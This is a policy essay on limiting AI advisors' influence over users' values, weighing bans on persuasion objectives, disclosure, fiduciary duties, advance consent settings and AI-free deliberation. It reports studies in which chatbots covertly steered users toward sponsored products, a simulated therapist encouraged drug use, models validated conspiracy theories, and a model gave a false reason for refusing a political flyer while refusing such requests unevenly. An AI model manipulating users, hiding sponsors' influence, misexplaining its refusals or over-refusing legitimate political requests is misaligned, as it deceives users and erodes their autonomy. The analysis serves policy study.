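But an AI with no incentive to change people may still change them. In a simulated recommendation service, path-specific training slowed the drift in users' interests with almost no loss of accuracy. Some drift remained because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw, and even random recommendations shifted their interests somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method is safe only where undirected influence is mostly harmless. Williams and colleagues doubt that any method proposed so far is enough without unrealistic assumptions.

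### What companies promise, and a proposal about data

Some developers already limit how their AI may influence users. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, tells Claude by default not to psychologically manipulate users against their own interests, for example by creating false urgency or exploiting emotions. Businesses that build products on Claude can't switch this off. They may restrict what Claude does but may not make it work against its users. A meat producers' association, for example, could have Claude discuss only recipes but couldn't have it exploit a user's loneliness. On contested political topics such as abortion, Claude may explain the arguments but by default doesn't share its own opinion.

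OpenAI has similar rules. The October version of its *Model Spec* (2025) says the company will not allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about an earlier version, says that models should avoid steering users in pursuit of an agenda. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds a commitment to optimise for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does users no good. This commitment is the closest of all these rules to a ban on objectives, because it concerns what the company optimises for as well as how the model behaves.

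OpenAI still decides for itself what benefits users, and outsiders can't see the training records that would show whether it does what it promises. Shany similarly complains in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the constitution gives little idea of how Anthropic builds it into Claude's training. A legal ban could require companies to keep such records and open them to inspectors.

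The ban would also have to apply to AI companies' customers. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Their study had ethics approval, but a political party could upload the same kind of data.

In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (2025), the law professor Martin Skladany proposes restricting what a model is trained on instead of what it is rewarded for. He wants lawmakers to keep behavioural economics and neuroscience, including research on framing, loss aversion, anchoring and herd behaviour, out of training data. On this view, a model trained without this research would be less able to exploit people's weaknesses. Like the ban on objectives, this rule concerns something the developer controls and an inspector could check.

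Persuasion experiments give little reason to expect that withholding knowledge of persuasion techniques from a model would stop it from changing people's beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues found that supplying facts worked best, while moral reframing and deep canvassing, two techniques from persuasion research, did worse than a bare instruction to persuade. A model trained on people's reactions could also learn their weaknesses from the ratings, without a theory of them. An AI advisor without knowledge of framing also couldn't warn a woman that a farm's advertisement was using it on her.

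*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on whether removing data is the right remedy. It compared small models trained without harmful documents with models that saw those documents alongside short comments written from the standpoint of a set of values. The models that had seen the comments from the start followed those values more closely and were harder to trick into harmful answers. The study removed harmful texts in general, not behavioural science, and did not measure manipulation. Still, the result suggests that showing a model how to regard dangerous material can work better than removing it from the training data.

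### Proxies, teachers and open models

A company could avoid the ban by never measuring belief change and rewarding approval or time spent instead, and still end up with an AI that changes people's beliefs. Lawmakers could add these proxies to the ban, but that would ban most of the industry's products, because so many chatbots learn from human ratings. It seems more workable to ban only the explicit objective and require a developer that trains on a proxy such as approval to check before release whether conversations move users' views, or show that it had withheld any reward for moving them. The developer could check this with before-and-after ratings like those in the *Science* study. It would have to look at small groups, since an average could easily hide the 2 percent of users whom a model had learned to treat differently. If it found a shift, the regulator would have to decide whether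 the shift was acceptable. The ban was meant to avoid that judgement, although the regulator would make it once per model rather than once per conversation.

Teachers and therapists also set out to change beliefs. A physics tutor succeeds when pupils stop thinking that heavy objects fall faster, and a therapist may hope that a depressed patient will stop believing he is worthless. A ban without exceptions would forbid training AI to do either, or to correct false beliefs. For factual subjects, the developer can usually reward something other than belief change. It can score the tutor on whether pupils solve new problems correctly, which a persuasive falsehood wouldn't help them do. Therapy is harder because it has no answer key. The natural exception there is for changes the patient has asked for, since training AI to change beliefs is most worrying when someone else chooses the direction.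 That exception would also cover requested changes outside therapy, such as helping someone who wants to lose her taste for bacon. Exempting anything sold as therapy would be a mistake, because in experiments by Williams and colleagues a simulated therapist learned to encourage drug use.

A ban would be hardest to enforce on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Hackenburg and colleagues applied their reward model to Llama 3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, and raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Inspectors won't see the records of a training run in someone's home, and the safeguards that large companies put on their own models don't apply there.

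The builder of such a model would still need data and an audience. The reward model used data from tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants, which are expensive to collect, though others could reuse the model if it leaked. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that many people would choose to sit through a long political argument with a machine, as the study's participants were paid to do. An assistant that millions of people consult about recipes and tax forms already has an audience, and inspectors can visit the company that makes it. A domestic campaign that retrained an open model would have to spend money to reach voters, and rules like Finnveden's could apply to that spending, but they would not stop a foreign government that ran the model through fake accounts.

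## The case for making AI advisors disclose whom they serve

A disclosure rule would let a company build an AI advisor with any aim, as long as it told users what that aim was. A supermarket could offer the woman who is thinking about meat a free cooking assistant that favours its own sausages, if it told her so. She could then ask someone else, or take the assistant's views on pigs less seriously, as people do with a car salesman's opinion of the car. The supermarket could still make the case to her for eating meat. Supporters like that nobody has to decide which influence is manipulative.

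Some supporters of disclosure also think an AI advisor that people trust with intimate matters should be obliged to put their interests first, as the law expects doctors and lawyers to do for their clients. A user may have told such an advisor about her marriage, her health and her loneliness, which she would otherwise discuss only with a friend or a doctor.

### Five parties behind one answer

American agency law assumes that one party acts on behalf of another. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, don't fit this pattern, because trainers, hosts, app developers and users all shape what they do. Advertisers and governments may shape their behavior too, so a disclosure rule would have to cover several kinds of influence.

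| Party | What it may want from her advisor | What she would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The woman herself | An honest answer | Whether training rewarded honesty or her approval |
| Developer | Subscriptions, time spent, no scandals | Positions the model learned in training |
| Advertiser | Sales of meat | Who paid, and whether payment affects the answers |
| Business customer, such as a supermarket | Sales of its own products | Hidden instructions |
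| Government | Silence on certain subjects | Laws, formal requests and informal pressure |

Hidden instructions would be easy to publish. A business usually gives them in a system prompt, a text that the model processes before the conversation and that the user doesn't see. Contracts with advertisers would also be easy to disclose, because they are already on file. Positions a model learned in training are harder to disclose, because the developer may not know about them. For example, a model can pick up from its training text the view that pigs matter less than dogs, without anyone at the company choosing it. The developer could only test for such leanings and publish the results.

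The US Federal Trade Commission is more concerned with positions that companies deliberately train into their models. In July 2026 it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, considers it speculative that companies do this. A rule about factual questions would miss much of what matters for value reflection, since an advisor can get every fact about pigs right and still steer the woman on how much their suffering counts.

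### Balkin's information fiduciaries

A fiduciary is someone legally required to act for another person's benefit, such as a trustee managing a child's inheritance. TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* quotes a 1928 opinion by Judge Cardozo that holds a trustee to "something stricter than the morals of the market place". The law professor Jack Balkin wants to apply this idea to companies that collect personal data. Under his proposal, as Khan and Pozen summarise it in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, companies such as Facebook and Google would owe their users the duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty that doctors, lawyers and accountants owe their clients.

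A duty of care would require the company behind an AI advisor to take reasonable steps to avoid harming the woman through bad advice, such as testing whether the advisor's answers about diet are safe. A duty of confidentiality would forbid the company from selling a meat producers' association what she said about her loneliness. A duty of loyalty would forbid the company from using that information against her. Loyalty matters most for value reflection, because an advisor can be competent and discreet and still steer her towards whatever earns the company most.

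In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks notes that Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain's original fiduciary proposal shaped academic debate but never took hold in law. Marks blames the nature of digital platforms, not fiduciary thinking itself. Balkin and Ian Ayres have since extended the approach to AI. They call AI systems "risky agents without intentions" and would judge them by objective standards, including fiduciary standards where the AI does a fiduciary's job. A user would then not have to prove that anyone meant to mislead her.

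Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* would require both the company that trained the model and the one that offers it to users to serve the user's best interests within the task she delegated, free from undisclosed conflicts of interest. This duty is fairly clear when the task is to book a flight, but much less clear when she wants help deciding what she values. Unlike a lawyer's client, who usually knows what he wants to win, she may change her idea of her own interests along the way.

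Khan and Pozen object that a company can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. If an advisor earns more the longer the woman talks to it, the shareholders gain from keeping her talking, while loyalty to her might mean telling her to ring her brother. LPE Project's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, which defends Balkin, quotes Khan and Pozen's verdict that the proposal could cure "at most a small fraction" of the problems with online platforms. They think even that would undercut directors' duties to shareholders, the principles of fiduciary law, or both.

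A statutory duty to users can coexist with directors' duties to shareholders, because directors may not break the law to raise profits. It would limit what they can do for shareholders, as food safety law does now. Some hospitals have shareholders, and their doctors still owe duties to patients. The practical problem is harder to answer. A company that earns its money from users' attention will interpret loyalty as narrowly as the courts allow, and if the courts interpret it strictly, the duty starts to resemble a ban on the business model.

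Disclosure would still have a role even under a strict duty of loyalty. Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, points to professional rules that let an advisor proceed despite a conflict of interest if the client knows about it and consents. Such rules assume that clients can make good use of what they learn.

### Sponsors in the conversation

Google extended advertising to its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), the test reportedly reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within six weeks. OpenAI's commitment to optimise for users' benefit rather than revenue seems to forbid letting advertisers steer the answers. Anthropic's rule that businesses may not turn Claude against its users would similarly limit sponsors. But users cannot easily check whether a company follows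 such rules.

Models tend to go along with a sponsor when their instructions favour it. *Just Ask for a Table* re-examines an experiment in which Wu and colleagues gently nudged 23 models towards a sponsored flight, and most recommended it even though it cost about twice as much as the alternative. The follow-up found that asking for a table, in a request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words), defeated the sponsored recommendations in 12 models. Few users will think to do this unless they suspect a sponsor, which is an argument for telling them when there is one.

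A label alone may do very little, though. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. With ordinary search placement, 22.4 percent of people chose a sponsored book, hardly more than picking at random would give. With a chatbot promoting the sponsored books, 61.2 percent did, and most people noticed no steering. An explicit "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect. When the researchers told the model to hide its intent, people's accuracy in detecting the promotion fell below 10 percent.

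Choosing an e-book matters little to most people, so the participants may have been happy to take even a sponsor's suggestion. The woman would probably be more careful about a question that had bothered her for months. Still, the label that failed in the experiment was almost exactly what a simple disclosure law would require.

### Governments' limits on speech

Government influence is harder to label than an advertisement, because it may reach a model without anyone at the company knowing. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) looked for signs of it in ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026 its researchers gave each model seven requests about the authorities in ten places. Five (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce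 laws against criticising the authorities, and five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The researchers named four targets in each place, such as the king or the government, and repeated every request five times, collecting 13,524 answers. They wrote in English from an address in Australia, outside the reach of all ten governments.

The models refused 34 percent of requests for a critical protest flyer or limerick about the restrictive places, and 14 percent about the permissive ones. The gap varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59 percent of requests about restrictive places and 16 percent about permissive ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30 percent and none, and Grok 4 Fast never refused. When asked for opinions, the models declined 41 percent of the time for both groups. But when they did answer, they were more likely to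 advise against protesting if the government was restrictive, often because of the danger or legal risk.

The Oversight Board could not tell what caused this. It might be bias in the training data, a side effect of safety training, or deliberate restriction. The study also used only a few prompts and tested the underlying models, not the apps that most people use.

The Board wants companies to publish how they respond to government requests that affect their models, from training onwards. It also wants them to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has influenced an answer, and which country is involved. The company would have to provide this notice because the models' own explanations were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write a flyer against the president of Turkey, on the grounds that it did not do this for any political figure in any country. Yet it wrote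 a flyer against Donald Trump all five times, and did the same with King Charles. A user who believed the explanation would have been worse informed than one who got no explanation. If a model has absorbed a restriction from its training text, the company has no government request to report, so it would have to run tests like the Board's to detect it.

### What people do with a disclosure

A well-known experiment suggests that disclosure can leave people worse off. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had students guess the value of the coins in six jars. The guessers saw each jar for ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more for more accurate guesses. Their advisors could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Some advisors earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was too high. In one version, a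 bold note under the advice disclosed that the advisor earned more from high guesses.

| | Advisor gains from accuracy | Advisor gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Advisor gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure led the advisors to add another $4 to their advice, while the gap between advice and guess grew by only about $2.50. Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisors' behaviour. They may have felt free to exaggerate once the guessers had fair warning, or they may have expected the guessers to discount the advice and raised it to compensate. (The jars held $18.16 on average, so the disclosed group's average guess was almost perfect. That was luck: people tend to underestimate coins, and individual guesses were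 further off.)

A follow-up in Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, used house prices, which people estimated more accurately. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisors who profited from high guesses suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 when they had to write out their conflict of interest by hand. This time the guessers discounted the advice significantly.

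An AI advisor has no conscience to ease, so the first explanation could apply only through the people who build it. The second could apply without anyone intending it. If a company trains an advisor to increase sales while a "Sponsored" label is on the screen, training will favour whatever overcomes the caution the label causes.

Guessers also had trouble correcting for the bias when they were told its typical size. Robertson repeated the jar experiment online, with advice based on the 2005 averages, and told some people that advisors with this conflict typically gave estimates $7.68 too high. They could have subtracted that amount, but their average error did not fall, and some ignored the advice altogether. The woman is in a worse position, because nobody can tell her how much a sponsor has inflated the case for eating meat.

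Warnings don't seem to protect people from biased writing assistants either. The experiment about social media that Cheong describes comes from Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. In a larger successor, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about societal issues in two experiments, and those who got biased autocomplete suggestions moved towards the AI's position. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that the team had warned people about the bias before or after they wrote, and that "nothing helped". Most people didn't think the suggestions were biased or notice that their views had changed, so they may have seen nothing to correct.

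Some laboratory experiments find that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying on purpose. An AI advisor that learned its bias from ratings or training text gives no sign of lying on purpose.

### Disclosure for auditors, journalists and rivals

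Defenders of disclosure reply that someone other than the user can read it. If a supermarket had to publish its assistant's instructions, one journalist could find the line about sausages and report it. Auditors could compare the instructions with what the assistant does. The Oversight Board's researchers needed thousands of requests to find a pattern, and they still couldn't identify its cause. Company records of government pressure would have given them somewhere to start. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* proposes a contract that lists an AI agent's duties, including loyalty and disclosure, in terms testers can measure. Companies would look for ways around such rules, as Cain expects human advisors to do. For instance, a sponsor might fund training data instead of buying a recommendation.

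The best evidence for this reply concerns rival advisors. When Robertson gave people a second, unbiased advisor, disclosing the first one's conflict cut their average error from $3.97 to $2.75, because they knew whom to rely on. A rival AI could use the same information to point out what a sponsored advisor had left out. But disclosure also made people trust an advisor with a conflict less even when it gave good advice, and their errors were then $1.21 larger than with an advisor whose interests matched theirs.

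Deck and Tracy suggest in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that competition for clients may make mandatory disclosure unnecessary. That depends on clients noticing when they need better advice, and Robertson's participants didn't. Those with no advisor were the most confident and did the worst. In the experiment, the second opinion was free and nobody had to ask for it, but in life people have to look for one. Some American states therefore require older people to get independent advice before they take out a reverse mortgage, a loan against their home. A similar rule could make a sponsored AI advisor show an unsponsored answer beside its own. It is fairly easy to say what unbiased advice would be about coins and mortgages. It is harder for the question of what the woman owes to pigs, because even an unsponsored advisor may have learned its answer from people who eat them.

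## The case for letting people set limits in advance

A woman who knows exactly whom her AI advisor serves, and trusts it, still might not want it to question her views on meat whenever she asks for a recipe. Her neighbour might enjoy that. Supporters of prior consent, which is permission given before any influence begins, think each person should decide which values an AI may question, by what means and for how long. Surgeons need the same kind of permission, and operating without it would be assault.

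In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence its users, though the others may not have raised the subject. Many opponents wanted to make their own decisions. Others feared bias, by which some meant a Western or white male viewpoint and others a "woke" one. A single rule about influence would overrule many people, and personal limits could avoid that.

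### A table of permissions

A full scheme might work as follows. The woman lists topics and decides what the advisor may do on each.

| Topic | Answer her questions | Offer counterarguments | Urge her to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating animals | Yes | Only when she asks | No |
| How much she drinks | Yes | Yes | Yes, for three months |
| Her marriage | Yes | No | No |

Before replying, the advisor checks its draft against the table and removes anything she hasn't allowed. It shouldn't tell her that it knows a devastating argument she has barred, because that would be a fairly effective way to get her to allow it.

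The advisor also keeps a record that only she can open. It shows what she first said about a topic, what she says now, which arguments came up in between, and who raised them. She can tighten a limit immediately, but to loosen one she has to wait two weeks and then confirm, so that she can't do it in the middle of a conversation that moves her. She can revoke any permission at any time without giving a reason, which stops further influence but doesn't undo what has already happened.

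Parts of this proposal already exist. The leading chatbots accept standing instructions, so she can write "don't lecture me about meat", and some let users read and delete what the system remembers about them. By default, Claude doesn't share its opinion on abortion, which works like a limit Anthropic has set for everyone. Researchers have also proposed a second AI that checks an agent's plans against rules the user has picked, with adjustable strictness. But she can delete a standing instruction in seconds, and nobody checks whether the chatbot follows it. The waiting period and the record of changing values appear to be only proposals.

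### Why not ask afterwards?

A simpler scheme would let the AI try to influence her and then ask whether she was glad. The philosopher L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein have defended such a test for nudges, which steer people towards an option while leaving them free to choose otherwise. As Micah Carroll and colleagues describe the test in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a nudge passes if people judge themselves better off afterwards. The advisor that reassured the woman until her doubts faded would pass easily, because successful influence also changes the person judging it.

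Sharma and colleagues found something like this among Claude users. In about 50 cases, people came to believe conspiracy theories and other distortions that the AI had validated, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. In about 50 others, people sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted or coached, and they often regretted it at once. Those who regretted it could still judge what they had done by their old standards. The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted value judgments, but they could have detected one only if the user had recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation, and someone whose values had really changed would not have done that.

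The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a stricter test, under which people must agree both before and after a nudge that it is beneficial. Prior consent would meet the first requirement if earlier conversations with the AI hadn't already shaped that consent.

### A believer lifts his own bar

Suppose a man who goes to Mass every week tells his AI advisor never to challenge his faith, but lets it offer counterarguments on everything else, including family and work. In March he complains that his daughter has moved in with her boyfriend. The advisor explains how she probably sees it and suggests that parents who voice disapproval may lose touch with their children. He calls her, and it goes well. In June he is exhausted, and the advisor suggests dropping some commitments, including the parish council. In September he asks how historians date old manuscripts, and he can't help applying the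 answer to the Gospels. By the next spring he sees less of his churchgoing friends, thinks his priest is rather harsh, and finds it odd that he ever banned an honest question. He asks to remove the limit, waits two weeks, and confirms the request.

The advisor never broke a rule, and its conversations with the man could have come about in either of two ways. He may have grown, with some help, into someone who isn't afraid of questions. Or the company may have trained the advisor on time spent, and the advisor learned that men who leave parish councils chat with it more in the evenings. Gradual change is hard to notice in ordinary life too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of love, where no single smile, coffee or dinner transforms anyone, but decades later the couple have become people they couldn't have imagined.

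He could have barred everything that might affect his faith, but then the advisor couldn't have helped with his daughter. A summary of the year's record, given to him during the waiting period, would help him more. He would see that it was the advisor that had brought up the parish council, and he might think again. Patterns across many users would be better evidence. If a third of believers lifted such bars within a year of using one company's advisor, and hardly any similar users of other advisors did, an auditor would have good reason to examine how the company had trained its advisor.

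### Which self should decide

The man set a limit and later lifted it, so the scheme has to favour either his earlier self or his later one. The usual model for favouring the earlier self is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' lethal song. He had his crew plug their ears and tie him to the mast, and told them to keep him there even if he begged for release.

Psychiatry has a version of setting limits in advance, the self-binding directive or Ulysses contract, in which patients consent while well to compulsory treatment in a later crisis. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, the patient and a member of the treatment team sign the directive, and the patient can't revoke it in the circumstances it was written for. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008 (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding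 directives*).

Many patients support self-binding directives. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed explanations from 565 people in a British survey. Of these, 82 percent endorsed the directives, and 89 percent of the endorsers said that illness distorts their thinking. Of the 65 who rejected the directives, 26 said their thinking is valid when they are unwell. Only about 6 percent of those who received the survey completed it, so the true level of support is uncertain.

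These patients can say which of their states is the ill one, but a man who has lost his faith isn't ill, and he may see the loss as a recovery. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* discusses a closer parallel: contracts that clinicians would enforce while the patient is most likely still legally competent. Permanently binding a competent man to his old opinions is hard to justify. A two-week delay is much easier to defend because it leaves the decision with him.

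Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears that he may then lose his ideals. He would want more than a delay. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. On his view, the rich man who later asks to be released from the socialist's commitment is somebody else. But if so, it is unclear what right the socialist has to bind him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same dispute over people with dementia whose present wishes conflict with instructions they wrote earlier.

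Paul doubts that the earlier self knows enough to decide. In her best-known example, you can become a vampire, but you can't know beforehand what being one will be like (Paul 2019). You might also come to want quite different things. A lifelong believer has the same kind of difficulty imagining life without faith, so his refusal is no better informed than his consent would be. Some critics reply that people can learn a good deal from similar experiences, as someone who has raised a younger sibling knows something about parenthood. The believer may have friends who left the Church, but if Paul is right, he can learn little from their happiness about what his own life would be like.

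### Three ways to score the same advisor

Carroll and colleagues show how much depends on which version of a person evaluates an AI's actions. In their model, θ is a person's state of mind, including values, beliefs and moods, and R(θ, a) is the score that someone in state θ gives to the AI's action a. The AI's action can change θ, which changes the scores that later actions receive.

In one example, an AI acts three times, each time either leaving Bob alone or showing him conspiracy theories. At first, Bob scores being left alone at 10 and conspiracy theories at −100. One exposure turns him into a believer, who scores conspiracy theories at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's state is θ₀ at the start and θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ after the first, second and third actions.

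| Whose judgment counts | What the AI maximises | Always leave Bob alone | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | R(θ₀, a₁) + R(θ₀, a₂) + R(θ₀, a₃) | 30 | −300 |
| Bob at each moment | R(θ₀, a₁) + R(θ₁, a₂) + R(θ₂, a₃) | 30 | 100 |
| Bob at the end | R(θ₃, a₁) + R(θ₃, a₂) + R(θ₃, a₃) | 30 | 300 |

Only judging every action by what Bob wants at the start protects him. Judging each action by what he wants at that moment favors changing him, because the converted Bob's gains soon make up for the initial loss of 100. With only two actions, leaving him alone would score 20 and changing him would score 0, so changing him scores better the longer the relationship lasts.

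Deferring to a person's earlier self isn't always safe, though. If Bob had already believed in conspiracy theories when the AI learned his preferences, the AI would follow the same rule and keep feeding them to him, even if he later began to doubt them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that followed his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

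Carroll and colleagues then apply Bob's numbers to a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudge now but will be glad of it once she has more energy. Many people who sided with the earlier Bob would side with the later Diana, and the numbers can't explain the difference because they are the same in both cases. The paper acknowledges that its model can't directly express what people want to happen to their own preferences. Prior consent would supply some of this information. Diana could say on a good day that she wants a push when she is tired, and Bob could say that he never wants to see conspiracy theories.

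The most cautious rule in the paper lets the AI act only if every self the person might become would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. In both Bob's and Diana's cases, only doing nothing meets this test. Kanwal and Tran object that such a rule would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. They would instead limit how far an AI may shift someone's preferences and beliefs, and check whether the person endorses the result at the end. Pettigrew would have people give weights to their past, present and future selves and maximise the weighted total. But the believer's earlier and later selves would probably choose different weights.

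### Consent by habit

Cookie banners show how repeated requests for consent can fail. European websites ask visitors for permission to track them, and many people click whatever makes the banner go away, because they came to the site for something else, the harm from agreeing is remote, and the next site will have another banner. After a few hundred banners, their clicks are very weak evidence of what they want.

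One advantage of limits on AI is that the woman could set them once for all her conversations. A company could easily undo this advantage by having the advisor interrupt with "Your settings prevent a full answer. Allow this once?" Late at night, in the middle of a quarrel with her brother, she would probably tap yes. A decent scheme would forbid such requests and make her open the settings herself to change a limit. She could also have software answer the pop-ups for her. *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy* discusses AI agents that would decline unwanted privacy terms on a consumer's behalf, but warns that companies may find new ways to keep their advantage.

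Many people may not want limits. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations in which Claude might distort someone's value judgments, and found that the users had nearly always asked for its verdict, with questions like "am I wrong", and rarely pushed back. Asking for a verdict is a kind of consent, but people give it when they are upset and want an ally.

Defenders respond by proposing protective defaults. An AI advisor could answer questions and give counterarguments on request, but not urge users to change their values unless they had turned that on. Developers could support this with path-specific training, which gives an AI no reward for changing its user's views. People who ignored the settings would be protected, whereas dismissing a cookie banner often leads to being tracked. But the default would still be a single rule for the many people who never change it, which would give whoever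 wrote it a lot of power. The wording of the settings page would also affect what people chose.

### Bad values, children and friends

A man who despises immigrants could use advance limits to block any challenge to his contempt. Carroll and colleagues give the milder example of Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learned his preferences while he still endorsed unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot may keep encouraging those ways of thinking even if he would otherwise have come to question them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that an AI that anchors people to their present values may keep them from experiences that would help them grow. In its simulations, stronger anchoring to past preferences left the population worse off, and updating the AI's model of users more quickly offset only part of the harm.

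The scheme could reduce this problem by limiting what a bar can do. The man could stop his advisor from volunteering criticism, but he couldn't make it agree with him or lie to him. If he asked whether immigrants commit more crime, he would get an accurate answer. He might also have to renew the bar every year, which would at least make him look at it again. None of this would force him to listen, but he can already avoid newspapers and relatives who disagree with him.

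Children are a harder case, because their parents would set the limits. A child can't consent on behalf of the adult she will become, and the adult's later approval proves little, since the upbringing helped produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses parents who must decide whether a deaf child gets a cochlear implant, ideally before the age of three. Either way, the child grows up as someone who can't easily judge the life she didn't have. A sensible default would let an AI answer children's questions but not push them toward a view, and would give them control topic by topic as they grew up. Parents shouldn't be able to switch off answers altogether, because then a fifteen-year-old in a strict home couldn't ask the AI what other people believe.

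A further reply is that people can consent to a process even when they can't judge its outcome. Without deciding in advance whether to become a vegetarian, the woman could ask for a month of the best arguments on both sides, with no flattery and no mention of her friends, followed by a month in which the advisor doesn't raise the subject. This fits Paul's answer to the vampire problem, which Bykvist (2015) summarises in *Transformative Experience*, a review of Paul's book. On Paul's view, such a choice can be rational if you value the discovery itself, whether or not the experience turns out to be good. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit adds that it is reasonable to approach big changes in small, reversible steps, as couples do when they live together before marrying.

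However, the believer also lost his faith through small steps, and he had agreed to the process. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes an "autonomy trap" in which people let companies train AI on their data, and the resulting systems can later narrow their choices in ways they couldn't foresee. Consent to influence carries a similar risk, because each process a person approves may change how they judge the next. It would be safer if every permission expired and someone other than the AI company, perhaps a friend the user had named, could review the record before a major limit was lifted.

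Even careful settings cover only the person who chose them. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which altering people's feeds changed the emotions they expressed, without anyone trying to persuade them. The woman could refuse every kind of influence from her own advisor and still hear an AI's arguments from her brother, who had allowed his advisor to try to persuade him. She could prevent this only by limiting what he discusses with his own AI, which this scheme leaves for him to decide.

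## The case for keeping some deliberation free of AI

In AI-free deliberation, people deliberately exclude AI systems from their discussions and decisions. The woman can't control what her brother discusses with his AI, but they could agree not to use AI in their Sunday arguments. A town could do the same when it decides what its schools should serve. The case for doing this starts with a recurring problem in the other proposals, which is that they need a judge, an inspector or an auditor to tell good influence from bad, and nobody can do that reliably yet. If these people use AI for help and the leading models share a bias, they may all miss it.

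A group that reasons without AI gives everyone else something to compare with. If people who talked only to one another keep reaching different conclusions about animals from people who consulted chatbots, the difference is worth investigating. People in such a group can still bully and mislead each other, but the comparison is useful even if their judgment is no better than AI's, as long as it goes wrong in different ways. A country could still use AI for most things, such as planning bus routes, and keep it out of only a few decisions that rest mainly on values and are hard to reverse, such as the law on assisted dying or how much to let AI decide in future.

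### Juries, ballots, silence periods and conclaves

Courts sometimes sequester a jury, which means housing the jurors in a hotel so that they don't see news coverage and nobody can bribe or threaten them. Court officers escort the jurors and screen their calls and newspapers. This is expensive and hard on jurors, so judges seldom order it. The jury in O. J. Simpson's murder trial was sequestered for 265 days in 1995 and lost ten members. Most jurors go home at night with an instruction not to look up the case. In a Florida drug trial in 2009, nine jurors looked it up anyway, and the judge declared a mistrial.

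The secret ballot keeps out much less. A voter can listen to any amount of campaigning, and only the moment of choosing is private. But a landlord who has paid or threatened her can't check that she obeyed, and even a voter who wants to sell her vote has trouble proving that she delivered. The secret ballot works well because it doesn't depend on her honesty. (Phone cameras have weakened it, and postal voting was always weaker.)

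Some countries also ban campaigning just before a vote. Regulators can fine a broadcaster that breaks the ban, but they can do little about anonymous accounts. In 2023, during Slovakia's two-day ban, a fake recording spread online in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the election. The ban made it harder for him to respond.

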